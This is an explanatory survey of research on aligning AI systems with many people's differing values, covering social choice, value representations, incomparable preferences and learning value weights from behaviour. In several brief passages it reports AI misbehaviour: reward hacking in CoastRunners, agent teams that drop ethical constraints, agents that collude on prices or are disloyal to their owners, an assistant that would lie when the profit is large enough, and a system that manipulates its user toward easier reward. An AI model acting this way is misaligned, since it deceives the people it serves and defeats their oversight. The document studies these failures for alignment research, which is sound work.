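# Aligning multi-agent AI systems with the values of many people

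## The problem of aligning AI with many people at once

AI alignment is the field of research on making artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people want or value. Researchers have mostly studied whether one system correctly interprets one person's request and carries it out without causing harm. Aligning AI with many people is a wider problem, because several people with different wishes may depend on the same system, or several systems may act for different people and interact. The subject draws on computer science, economics, moral philosophy and voting theory.

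*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which four friends must choose between travelling by private car and car sharing. They agree to base the decision on power, tradition and safety. Each friend rates both options on each value from 1 to 7, and each gives the values different weights. The first friend gives the private car top marks on everything, and the fourth does the same for car sharing. The second thinks a private car gives more power, because people who share a car cannot go wherever they like whenever they like. But this friend is used to carpooling, and so sees sharing as the traditional option, and drives badly, and so also sees it as the safer one. The third finds the two equally safe and cares most about power, which this friend thinks car sharing provides.

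Suppose the four now hand the decision to an AI assistant. If it multiplies each friend's judgements by that friend's weights and adds up the results, three of the four favour car sharing, so car sharing would win a vote. The first friend would then get the worse option on every count. The assistant could instead protect whoever does worst, but that rule does not decide between the options here, since either one leaves a friend with the lowest possible score. Or it could propose that they travel separately. The assistant already knows everything about what each friend thinks, so better knowledge of the individuals would not tell it what to do for the group.

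### Three settings

Researchers use the same words for at least three different situations, and "aligned" means something different in each.

One AI system may serve many people, as the friends' assistant does. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a single agent, built on the kind of language model that runs a chatbot, that takes requests from several users whose interests conflict. Current software suits this case badly because the interfaces evaluated in the paper pass everyone's messages to the model as the words of one user, with each speaker's name written into the text. A system can also draw on the opinions of many people who are not in the conversation, as when a company trains a chatbot on the judgements of paid annotators and then offers it to everybody. "Aligned" could mean here that the system follows a collective preference, reached by a rule that the people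 concerned would accept, or that it reflects the spread of opinion. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a chatbot might vary its answer to a controversial question, or list several typical answers, because any single answer leaves out considerations on one side.

The problem changes when each person has their own agent. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) gives the example of voice agents in the Qwen app and on Honor's phones, which call restaurants and book appointments for their owners. An aligned agent in this setting stays loyal to its owner, even when the person on the other end of the line pushes back. Tests of general helpfulness can miss disloyalty because they count helping the other party as a success. If each of the four friends had a perfectly loyal agent, the agents would reproduce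 the friends' disagreement and would also have to negotiate. Even if every agent stayed loyal, the bargain they reached might not be good for the four friends together.

Lastly, the designer may work on the rules shared by many agents, some human and some artificial. Researchers in multi-agent systems call these rules norms. A norm permits, forbids, taxes or rewards certain actions for everyone in the system. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) uses income tax as an example. With a 20% tax, payday adds 0.8 of a salary to a worker's money instead of a full salary, so the same action leads to a different state of the world. In this account, a norm is aligned with a value to the extent that it leads to states people prefer in light of that value. The agents themselves may hold quite different values. Because people's preferences differ, one citizen may see a tax as well aligned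 with equality while another sees it as badly aligned.

The evidence so far suggests that good agents don't necessarily add up to a good system. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks, in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. The teams were better at reaching business goals but worse at keeping to their ethical specifications. Agents that worked on a narrow piece of the problem dropped the constraints that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct badly behaved ones. These teams shared a goal, so the result provides little direct evidence about agents whose owners compete. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), which builds on that work, still describes multi-agent alignment as "ripe for exploration".

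An older classification, from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), is based on the number of humans and the number of AI systems. It distinguishes single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi delegation, with the number of humans first. The friends' shared assistant is multi/single. Personal agents and shared rules are both multi/multi, so the classification does not separate work on each agent's loyalty from work on the rules around the agents.

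More usefully, *ARCHES* argues that single/single cases do not stay that way. Outsiders will want a share in controlling any powerful system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. Its owners can earn money by selling copies, and rival groups will try to build their own. It is less clear that this calls for new technical work. People have sometimes coordinated well through ordinary politics, as when governments agreed to ban ozone-destroying chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But the "flash crash" of May 2010 suggests that technical work may be needed, because trading algorithms belonging to competing firms helped to cause a sudden plunge in the US stock market.

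People who disagree can also use separate AI systems, which Conitzer and colleagues compare to a group splitting up for dinner because it cannot agree on a restaurant. But a split may divide people needlessly, and a national government may need one system for all its citizens. Unlike restaurants, separate AI systems may also interact and come into conflict.

### The basic terms

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment differed, were often shallow, and were sometimes missing. Some researchers use the term to mean that a machine's objective function matches a person's, and others to mean that a norm promotes a value. In another use, noted in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025), agents are "aligned" when their objectives fit one another's, so two price-fixing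 programs would count as aligned.

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, even a thermostat. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the word does not imply acting for someone else. When an agent does act for a person, that person is its principal, as each friend is a principal of the shared assistant. Economists also use "principal" for, say, an employer who must give an employee reasons to work in the employer's interest. Russell sees a large difference between the two cases because a robot, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own.

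A value is a general standard, such as safety or equality between men and women, by which a person judges actions or states of the world. Someone who values equality between men and women will prefer a world in which both earn the same pay. A preference is narrower and ranks one option above another, as the fourth friend ranks car sharing above the private car. Several values can lead to the same preference, so a choice alone does not show which of them produced it.

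A utility is a number that expresses how good an option is for someone. If only the order of the numbers matters, the utility is ordinal, and scoring car sharing 2 and the private car 1 means the same as scoring them 100 and 1. If the gaps matter too, the utility is cardinal, and the scores can show whether a friend likes sharing slightly better or far better. The standard justification for cardinal utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. As Russell (2022) recounts in *If We Succeed*, they required a rational agent's preferences to satisfy certain conditions, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C). Any agent that meets the conditions behaves as if it had a utility for each state and maximised their probability-weighted average. This does not make one friend's 7 equal to another friend's 7, so the rule of protecting whoever does worst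 relies on a further, unstated assumption that utilities can be compared between people.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define a value system as a set of values, a set of options, a table of judgements of how well each option does on each value, and weights that add up to 1. People can therefore disagree about the weights, the judgements, or both. The second and third friends give power different weights, and they also disagree about how sharing a car affects it. The second thinks sharing takes power away, while the third thinks sharing provides it. An assistant that had only the weights, and treated power as having a private car, could steer the third friend to the option this friend likes less.

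A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose what to do, such as "book the shared car unless it is more than ten minutes away". A policy can be random. For example, a language model's policy gives each possible response to a prompt some probability. A reward is a number the agent receives for what it does, such as one point for each friend who arrives on time. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error which policy collects the most reward.

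The usual mathematical model for this problem is a Markov decision process. It lists the possible states, the actions open to the agent in each, the probability of every next state given the present state and action, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. For a travel assistant, a state might record where the friends are and which cars are free, and an action would be a booking. Traffic would make the next state uncertain. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) adds values and norms to such a model. It simplifies by assuming that each action has only one possible outcome and that preferences along the way can be added up. The textbook version has a single reward function, but four principals have four, and the model has no rule for combining them.

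### What an AI system could be aligned with

Even an AI with only one principal could be aligned with different targets. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six. The right-hand column below applies them to the friend who carpools and drives badly.

| Target | The agent does what... | A travel assistant for the second friend |
| --- | --- | --- |
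| Instructions | the principal tells it to do | books exactly what the friend names |
| Expressed intentions | the principal means | understands that "the fastest car" does not mean a racing car |
| Revealed preferences | the principal's behaviour shows they prefer | books a shared car, because the friend usually takes one |
| Ideal preferences | the principal would want if rational and informed | checks whether sharing really is safer |
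| Interests | is objectively good for the principal | keeps the friend from driving, wish or no wish |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | also considers other road users |

Gabriel finds a problem with each of the first five. An agent that follows instructions literally can give people what they asked for but not what they wanted, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched should turn to gold. In a milder case, engineers trained an agent to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions are a better guide, but people can intend foolish or harmful things. Revealed preferences have the advantage that a machine can observe behaviour, but many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and some important situations, such as emergencies,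 are too rare to observe. People also choose things that harm them, and those who have lived with deprivation may have learned to want little.

Correcting for ignorance and poor reasoning is not enough, because a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Interests such as health, security and education are less disputed, but stealing may also be in a person's interest. Gabriel therefore favours values, or more exactly principles. A principle can combine the other targets by letting people direct the agent as they wish, within limits that protect everyone else.

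This part of Gabriel's discussion concentrates on one person and one agent. With four principals, the targets fail in new ways. Instructions can contradict each other, so an agent that takes them literally could not obey them all. To serve everyone's interests, an agent needs a rule for trading one person's off against another's. Aligning an agent with values raises the question of whose values to use, and Gabriel answers that we should look for fair principles rather than true ones.

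Gabriel also doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and add the values later. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise total reward, which suits utilitarian theories, since they seek the greatest sum of happiness. It is much less obvious how to make such an agent respect rights, which a gain to others does not justify violating.

### Where the agenda came from

Three lines of work led to the present subject. McKinlay and colleagues found that papers on value alignment began to appear in earnest around 2015, and Russell did much to shape the programme. Russell objects that AI has been built on a "standard model" in which people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue, although they can hardly ever state their objectives completely and correctly. *Human Compatible* (2019) proposed instead that a machine should aim only to realise human preferences, start out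 uncertain what these are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine has reason to defer to people, and to let them switch it off, because they know more about their preferences than it does. The basic version of this proposal involves only one human. Russell lists as open problems how a machine should decide when its actions affect several people, and what to do about malicious preferences and about people who mainly want more than their neighbours have.

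The work on norms developed at about the same time. Sierra and colleagues presented their definition of alignment at a workshop in 2019. Montes and Sierra (2020) applied it to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other, and adapted game theory's idea of an equilibrium by defining it in terms of values. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, set the larger goal of building systems that identify a person's value system, abide by it, and explain their behaviour in terms of it. Osman lists merging individual value systems into a collective one among the challenges that researchers are only starting to address.

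The third line of research drew on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Its modern form dates from the 1950s, but it had little contact with AI alignment until language models made the connection obvious. AI companies commonly train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators pick the better of two responses, the company trains a reward model on their choices to score responses, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. In December 2023 researchers from both fields met at a workshop in Berkeley, and Conitzer and colleagues drew on its discussions for a paper the next year. They objected that the method assumes a single true reward function behind everyone's answers and so treats disagreement as noise.

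Halpern, Micha and colleagues make the point more strongly in their June 2026 survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*: when annotators really disagree, fitting one score to their choices is already a way of combining their preferences, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. Research on norms has the opposite problem. Its value systems can be inspected down to each weight, but someone first has to get them from people.

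## Ways of representing what a person values

Before a computer can compare or combine people's values, someone has to write them in a form it can calculate with. Researchers have proposed several forms, and one may capture a disagreement that another leaves out.

The differences are easiest to see in a single example. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver who can take a short route through a congested city centre or a longer one by highway. The driver cares about efficiency, which depends on travel time, and sustainability, which depends on fuel. The city route takes 1.8 units of time and uses 2.0 units of fuel, while the highway takes 2.1 units of time and uses 1.2 units of fuel.

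### Five descriptions of one driver

Sierra and colleagues represent a person's values as preferences between states of the world. For each person and each value, a function called Prf takes two states and returns a number from −1 to 1. A positive number means the person prefers the second state based on that value, and zero means they find the two equally good. Only properties relevant to the value may affect the score. For example, the score for equality between men and women can depend on salaries and parental leave, but not on whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000.

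Suppose each of the driver's scores is the difference in cost between the two outcomes divided by the larger cost. Moving from the city outcome to the highway outcome then scores 0.40 for sustainability and −0.14 for efficiency. The simplest way to combine values in this account is to average their scores, which gives 0.13 in favour of the highway.

Because each score belongs to a pair of states, a change and its reverse can have scores of different sizes. A driver who would like to save fuel, but would hate to go back to wasting it, can score the first change 0.4 and the second −0.7. An ordinary utility function can't represent this, since the gap between two numbers is the same size in both directions. However, Prf depends only on outcomes. If the driver has promised a passenger to avoid the city, the promise affects the score only if the description of the outcome includes that the driver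 broke it.

*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) represents a person's values by how they judge actions. For each value, the person gives one score from −1 to 1 for doing an action and another for not doing it. The second score is useful because failing to do something good is not always bad. For sustainability, one driver might give 0.4 to taking the highway, which saves fuel, and 0 to not taking it, meaning that saving fuel is good but not a duty. A stricter driver who thinks it is wrong not to save fuel might give 0.4 and −0.4.

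A separate table compares the values themselves, two at a time, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 means indifference. In an example from Lera-Leri and colleagues, someone prefers environmental protection to economic development with a grade of 0.75. A driver who has never weighed efficiency against sustainability can leave that entry blank, which is different from entering 0.5. The definition is meant for merging many people's tables into one, and it does not include a rule for choosing a route from the two tables.

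The third approach, from *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d’Inverno, 2023), represents a value as a taxonomy, a network that runs from abstract concepts down to properties a computer can check. Each item can have a number for its importance. For the driver, "sustainability" might lead to "low fuel use" and then to "the trip burns less than 1.5 units", which the highway satisfies and the city route does not.

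One example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. The first community to use it was a group of single mothers, who understood fairness as balanced give and take and did not want members who asked for help but never offered any. This definition did not suit a community supporting older people, because the older people were not expected to volunteer. That community understood fairness as volunteers sharing the work evenly. The app's taxonomy now includes both meanings under "fairness", and each community gives zero importance to the parts it doesn't want.

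Osman and d'Inverno measure how well a community lives up to its idea of fairness by multiplying the importance of each property by the degree to which the community satisfies it, then averaging the products. In their example, give and take has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, and even sharing has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9, so the alignment is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475. This is less bad than it looks, since a community that fully satisfied both properties would score only 0.75.

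It is easy to get the properties wrong. The published formula for give and take is satisfied when a member's requests divided by their offers exceed 1, so software that copied it would reward people who ask for more help than they offer, which is what the single mothers were worried about. *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) states the rule correctly, with members allowed to ask for help at most 125% as often as they have given it. The error doesn't undermine the general idea, and explicit representations have the advantage that a reader can find such errors. A similar mistake in a learned reward function would be much harder to spot.

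Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues separate what values mean (the grounding) from how much each one matters (the value system, a set of weights). For a driver choosing between two routes, the grounding might score efficiency and sustainability as (−1.8, −2.0) for the city and (−2.1, −1.2) for the highway. If efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability, the city route scores 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6 and the highway scores −5.4. The driver takes the highway, even though it is less efficient, because it saves a lot of fuel and loses little time.

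According to the paper, the result depends on the units. If we measure fuel in a unit twice as large, the fuel figures become 1.0 and 0.6. The city route then scores −4.6 and the highway −4.8, so the same driver with the same weights chooses the city route. Calling one factor "twice as important" as another therefore has no meaning until someone has fixed the scales.

For decisions with many steps, such as a trip made up of road segments, each step has its own vector of rewards, and these vectors are added together. The researchers can then learn both the rewards and the weights from behaviour. They also assume that everyone shares one grounding, so their model cannot represent the second and third friends' disagreement about car sharing and power.

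The fifth and most common option is to keep only the total, −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway. This scalar (single-number) utility or reward is enough to choose between the two routes. But if the driver buys an electric car, we can't tell from the totals how to update them, whereas with the vector we would only have to replace the fuel numbers.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a sum of step-by-step scalar rewards also cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier. The designer has to anticipate this and include the promise in the description of the current state. A utility function over whole histories can express the wish, but such functions are so flexible that observing a person's behaviour does little to show which one fits them. If someone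 buys ten apples and then two oranges, perhaps they like apples more. But a utility of 1 for exactly that sequence and 0 for any other explains the purchases just as well, and it doesn't help us predict what they will buy next.

### Values that are not for sale

Values are commensurable if people can trade them off on a common scale. Fixed positive weights always make values commensurable, because a large enough gain in one value makes up for any loss in another. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that their consequentialist view, which judges by outcomes, "eventually commits to commensurable values". Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also acknowledge that their model contains no ethical imperatives.

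Suppose that an assistant is selling the driver's old car and must never lie to a buyer. We could count each euro of profit as 1 point and subtract 1,000 points for a lie. The assistant would then stay honest if a lie earned an extra €400, but it would lie for an extra €1,500. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points wouldn't prevent a lie that earned €10,001, and any other fixed penalty would also fail if the stakes were high enough. But if we knew that a lie could never earn more than €5,000, a penalty of 5,001 points would be enough. Weights can therefore imitate an absolute rule as long as the stakes have a known limit.

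Writing the rule into a taxonomy doesn't solve this by itself. Osman and d'Inverno allow properties that apply to actions, and give "lying is never acceptable" as an example. But their alignment score is an average, so an agent that breaks this rule and fully satisfies two other equally important properties would still score 0.67.

One repair is a lexical order, in which the assistant first compares options by the number of lies and considers profit only to break ties. It then never lies, however much profit a lie would bring. This violates continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for a utility function. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is an honest sale with a profit, B is an honest sale without one, and C is a lie. No such gamble exists, because the assistant prefers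 B to every gamble that includes any chance of C.

Hausner showed that dropping the continuity axiom leads to utilities that are lexically ordered lists of numbers. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on this result and identifies a condition under which no single reward can represent an agent's preferences in a Markov decision process, so the agent needs two rewards in order of priority.

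Lexical order has a serious drawback when the first value is a matter of degree. If the driver puts safety first and time second, even a tiny reduction in crash risk justifies any delay, so the driver would probably stay at home.

A constraint is less strict, because it sets a limit on one value and lets the agent pursue the others within it. The driver could accept a crash risk of up to one in a million and take the fastest route within that limit. But constraints can also lead to odd policies. Suppose one route has no risk and takes 60 minutes, and another has a risk of two in a million and takes 20. If the limit applies to the average risk, the best policy is to toss a coin each morning, for an average risk of one in a million and an average trip of 40 minutes. Shakerinava and colleagues find that optimal policies under lexical order keep many desirable properties that they lose under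 constraints. And if every route exceeds the limit, the driver can't choose between them using the constraint alone.

The right way to represent a rule depends on the rule. Lexical order suits a ban that an agent can always obey, such as a ban on lying. Rules about risks need limits or weights.

### One word, several meanings

Sierra and colleagues give four possible formulas for the value "equality" and apply them to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players have 6 points, and the first then betrays the second, gaining 9 points while the second gains nothing. The table shows how the first player would score this change under each formula.

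| What the first player prefers in the name of "equality" | Score for going from (6, 6) to (15, 6) |
| --- | --- |
| More equal totals | −0.6 |
| More equal totals, but only if my own total does not fall | 0.24 |
| A higher total for me, but only if equality does not fall | 0.3 |
| A higher total for me, whatever happens to equality | 0.6 |

Two people could both name equality as their most important value and give opposite scores to the same event, so their weights alone would not reveal the disagreement. The table also shows another risk of writing groundings by hand, which is that a formula may not match its description. The betrayal makes the totals less equal, so the second and third formulas, as described, should not favour it, but both give it a positive score.

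People can disagree about what a value means even when no one is stretching the word to suit themselves. Lera-Leri and colleagues mention that wearing black to a funeral shows respect in Western cultures, while some Asian cultures favour white. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, imagine two people who argue about a polluting factory from the same value, concern for others. One defends the factory because it brings jobs to the community, and the other opposes it because pollution harms the community.

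Taxonomies handle such cases best, because they put the different meanings side by side where people can discuss them. They can also accommodate new values, whereas the vector model needs a complete list at the start. Researchers often take that list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed a short set of basic values meant to apply everywhere. *Values in the Wild* (2025) instead examined real conversations with the AI model Claude, and found 2,483 different values that users stated explicitly and 3,307 that the model expressed. Every value on Schwartz's list seemed to have an equivalent among the model's values. This suggests that the short list leaves out detail more than whole areas of life, but an agent needs that detail in order to act.

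### Context and change

The importance of a value also varies with the situation. Osman and d'Inverno deal with this by keeping one general taxonomy and giving each context its own set of importance numbers. With scalar rewards, the obvious equivalent is to let the reward depend on the context as well as the state. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that this may be dangerous, because a system that adds up its rewards over all contexts has an incentive to get itself into contexts where reward is easy to obtain. For example, it might persuade its user to give it simpler instructions. They suggest leaving histories with different sequences of contexts unranked, so that the system does its best within each context but has no preference about which one it is in. It is unclear how to train a large system to do this.

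Tzeng and Dignum focus more on how choices affect values over time. Someone who cares about the environment may drive to work in a storm and make up for it by not taking the car to a museum at the weekend. A standard reward function can penalise both car trips, but it cannot penalise the weekend trip more because of the earlier one unless the state records past driving. A choice can also serve a value today and damage it later. In another of their examples, a parent takes the children to school by bike and arrives late for a meeting at work. The parent could then be less motivated to support an environmental policy at work that might have done far more good than the bike ride.

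They argue from such cases that AI systems should reason about values over long periods, that the field needs a richer theory of how values support and oppose one another, and that multi-agent systems are the right framework for conflicts between people. They are sceptical of the two usual ways of building in values. Rules, such as a ban on doctors sharing medical records without consent, are transparent, but someone has to foresee every exception and decide in advance which rule takes priority. Utility functions can express trade-offs, but they have to cover the same exceptions and the effects of time.

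The examples support the first two claims well. They support the third less well, since the parent on the bike has a conflict of values that involves nobody else. Tzeng and Dignum also don't offer a model, and they admit that it is unclear when a temporary departure from a value has become permanent. An assistant that accepts "I'll make up for it later" needs some way to tell when the time for doing so has passed.

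### Are preferences the wrong place to start?

All five representations produce a ranking or a score, which is also where much of the field starts. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in for them. They build on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who argue that this is a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise a cluster of views they call the "preferentist" approach: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that AI systems should satisfy the preferences of the person they serve, or the combined preferences of many.

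Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from the idea that people derive their preferences from reasons, such as finding a film artistic or a plan dishonest. Without knowing those reasons, we can't predict what someone would want in a new situation. A defender of utility functions could answer that the function should include these reasons, as the reward vector includes efficiency and sustainability. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that this helps but isn't enough. Travel time is easy to measure, but to judge whether an action is helpful, you have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it.

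One proposal is to model decisions in three stages, called "Evaluate, Commensurate, then Decide". A person first judges the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as possible, and then acts. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' model fits this scheme if the weighing always succeeds, so the two approaches are more similar than the rhetoric suggests.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' second premise is that this weighing does not always succeed. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. If the options were equally good, adding €10 to one would make it better, but here it wouldn't. A scalar utility cannot represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.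 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences had such gaps. They also concede that a scalar reward can be appropriate in narrow contexts, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to make the trade-offs. A scalar reward is therefore safe to use for our driver.

The defender may instead claim that a *rational* agent would have no gaps in its preferences, so a capable AI system should fill them in. The best argument for this is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off for certain. Suppose you can't rank a job in Rome against a job in Paris, whether or not the Paris job comes with a €100 bonus. You start with the Paris job and the bonus, and swap it for the Rome job, since Rome is not worse. You then swap Rome for Paris without the bonus for the same reason, which leaves you with your original job and €100 less.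 The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has developed the most extensive version of this argument, and also uses it to support the other conditions for expected utility.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on a reply by Elliott Thornley: you can avoid the loss if you never accept something worse than an option you previously turned down. Having given up Paris with the bonus, you refuse Paris without it. The disagreement is then about whether a rational choice may depend on the past. Gustafsson holds that only the options still ahead should matter, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the reply strongly challenges this principle. Thornley takes no position on what rationality requires and only discusses what advanced AI systems will do. His reply may be all we need to design such systems, because it shows that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without being exploitable in this way, provided it remembers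 what it has refused.

Preferences also change, and not always for the better, as when someone's surroundings are addictive. The usual answer is to aim for what Gabriel calls "ideal preferences", those the person would have if better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this answer when the change comes from learning, but it fails when someone comes to care about different things, for example by taking up a new way of life, because neither the earlier nor the later self is better informed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI. If alignment means only giving people what they say they want, a system that respects its users counts as no better aligned than one that has taught them to want what it provides.

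Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role. A general assistant should act as a good human assistant would, who doesn't pretend to know which country you should live in but helps you make an informed choice, and who may refuse to help you hurt others. The people affected would have to agree on these standards, so the problem of disagreement returns when the standards are chosen.

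Developers would still have to learn the standards from human judgements, which might seem to bring preferences back in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that developers would have to do this, and say they already do. Annotators who compare two chatbot answers mostly report which one is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would personally enjoy, so on this view their choices are evidence about a standard. In everyday cases, the resulting system might be hard to tell apart from one trained to satisfy preferences. The two would differ in hard choices like the one between the two countries, where a preference-satisfying system has to choose one and a good assistant does not.

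## Learning people's values from choices and comparisons

An AI system can't use a taxonomy of values or a set of weights until someone has filled in the numbers for real people. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) calls this task value inference and divides it into three steps. Identification finds the values that matter in a given context, estimation works out how much each person cares about each value, and aggregation combines the results for a whole society. Neither of the first two steps is easy, and both come before any question of fairness between people.

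To identify people's values, researchers can start from a general list such as Schwartz's. Liscio and colleagues object that such lists are too generic for practical use and that experts draw them up without involving the people concerned. Other researchers work with those people directly. One team, for example, used ethnography to find out what the users of a smart-home energy system valued. But such studies usually involve only a few people, and the results may not carry over to other decisions. Someone who generally puts freedom above safety might reverse the order during a pandemic.

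If we ask people in a questionnaire how much they value safety, their answers are often incomplete or hypothetical, and often don't match what they do. Behaviour is better evidence in this respect, but we often have to infer the values behind it. Liscio and colleagues therefore recommend using both people's actions and the reasons they give for them. Most algorithms use only actions or comparisons between options.

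### What behaviour reveals

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour, assumes it is the best available under some unknown reward, and looks for that reward. For example, if a driver always takes the highway, the program looks for a reward that makes the highway the best route.

Even a reward of zero for everything passes this test, because it makes every route equally good. Researchers therefore add another criterion. A common one is maximum entropy, which selects the most random policy consistent with the observations.

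Another difficulty is that behaviour may reveal only a person's favourite option, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate with three actions. If someone can choose a, b or c and always chooses a, any reward that ranks a first fits this behaviour, whether b comes second or last. Similarly, an assistant that has only ever seen a driver take the highway has no basis for choosing between the other roads if the highway closes.

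Preference-based learning uses comparisons instead, as companies do when they train reward models on annotators' choices. People can also compare trajectories (sequences of states and actions, such as complete trips). The program fits a reward that gives the preferred trajectory a higher total, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability of choosing one over the other. The pairs can include poor options, so comparing b with c can settle their order. The drawback is that someone has to make the comparisons.

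### Learning one person's value system

The algorithms of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues for a single agent use both methods. They learn the grounding from comparisons and the weights from behaviour.

For the grounding, experts compare pairs of trips on one value at a time, giving a number between 0 and 1 for how much better one trip is, where 0.5 means a tie. In practice, people could rate each trip on a scale, and a formula would convert the two ratings into this number. A neural network then learns a reward for each step of a trip, so that comparing the trips' total rewards reproduces the experts' numbers.

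The strength of each comparison matters because the program will later add the values together. If we know only that the highway is slower and saves fuel, we can't tell whether the fuel saved makes up for the time lost. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the network fits the numbers perfectly, and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, the learned totals differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't change any ranking. The proof covers only trajectories the experts compared. But in the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of p measured features, p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to learn the reward correctly everywhere.

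To find a person's weights, the program starts with a guess and uses it to combine the value rewards into one. It works out how often an agent with this reward would take each action in each state, then compares these counts with the person's. For example, if a driver uses fuel-saving roads more often than the simulated agent does, the program shifts weight towards sustainability. It repeats this until the counts match.

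Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithms in two simulations. In the first, firefighters in a burning high-rise trade off professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives whatever the consequences). The researchers simulated six firefighters who weighted these values differently, and the algorithm recovered every weight to within 0.002.

The second simulation, Roadworld, has 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai's network. Drivers choose routes by sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned policies took the same routes as the simulated drivers, apart from ties, but some of the learned weights were far from the drivers' actual weights. One driver gave two thirds of the weight to efficiency, one third to comfort and none to sustainability. The algorithm estimated 45% efficiency, 41% comfort and 15% sustainability. These errors arose because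 fast roads in this network also save fuel, so efficient routes are mostly sustainable too, and different weights lead to the same route.

The mistaken weights are good enough for an assistant that only has to imitate this driver on these roads. Even on random pairs of trips, including ones that no sensible driver would take, they gave the right preference 95% of the time. The error would matter more if someone built a new road that was fast but took a lot of fuel to drive. The assistant might avoid it to save fuel, which this driver doesn't care about.

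Both tests were easier than real life because the program calculated its counts from the agents' true policies. With a real driver, it would have to estimate the counts from a limited number of trips.

### Three measures for a society

One set of weights for everybody hides disagreement, while a separate set for each person takes a lot of data and tells us little about the society. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, look for something in between. They again assume a shared grounding, but they divide people into a few groups, or clusters, each with its own weights. Three measures, all between 0 and 1, show how well such a description fits:

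- **Coherence** shows how well the shared grounding matches what people think the values mean. For each person, we take the share of their comparisons on a value that the grounding gets wrong, average this over everyone, and subtract the result from 1.
- **Representativeness** is the same calculation for people's overall preferences, using the weights of each person's group.
- **Conciseness** shows how different the groups are. It is the share of pairs on which two groups' value systems disagree, taken for the two most similar groups.

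To see how they work, we can add a third route to the earlier example, a back road that takes 3.0 units of time and uses 1.0 unit of fuel. The city route is then the fastest, the back road uses the least fuel, and the highway is in between in both time and fuel. Four drivers compare every pair of routes.

| Driver | City or highway? | Highway or back road? | City or back road? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
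| Ana | city | highway | back road |
| Ben | highway | highway | city |
| Chloe | highway | back road | back road |
| Dev | highway | back road | back road |

The drivers agree about which routes are efficient. They also agree about sustainability, except that Ben thinks the highway is more sustainable than the back road, which runs through a nature reserve. A grounding based on fuel therefore gets one of Ben's three sustainability comparisons wrong. Its coherence is 1 − (1/3)/4 = 0.92 for sustainability and 1 for efficiency, or 0.96 on average.

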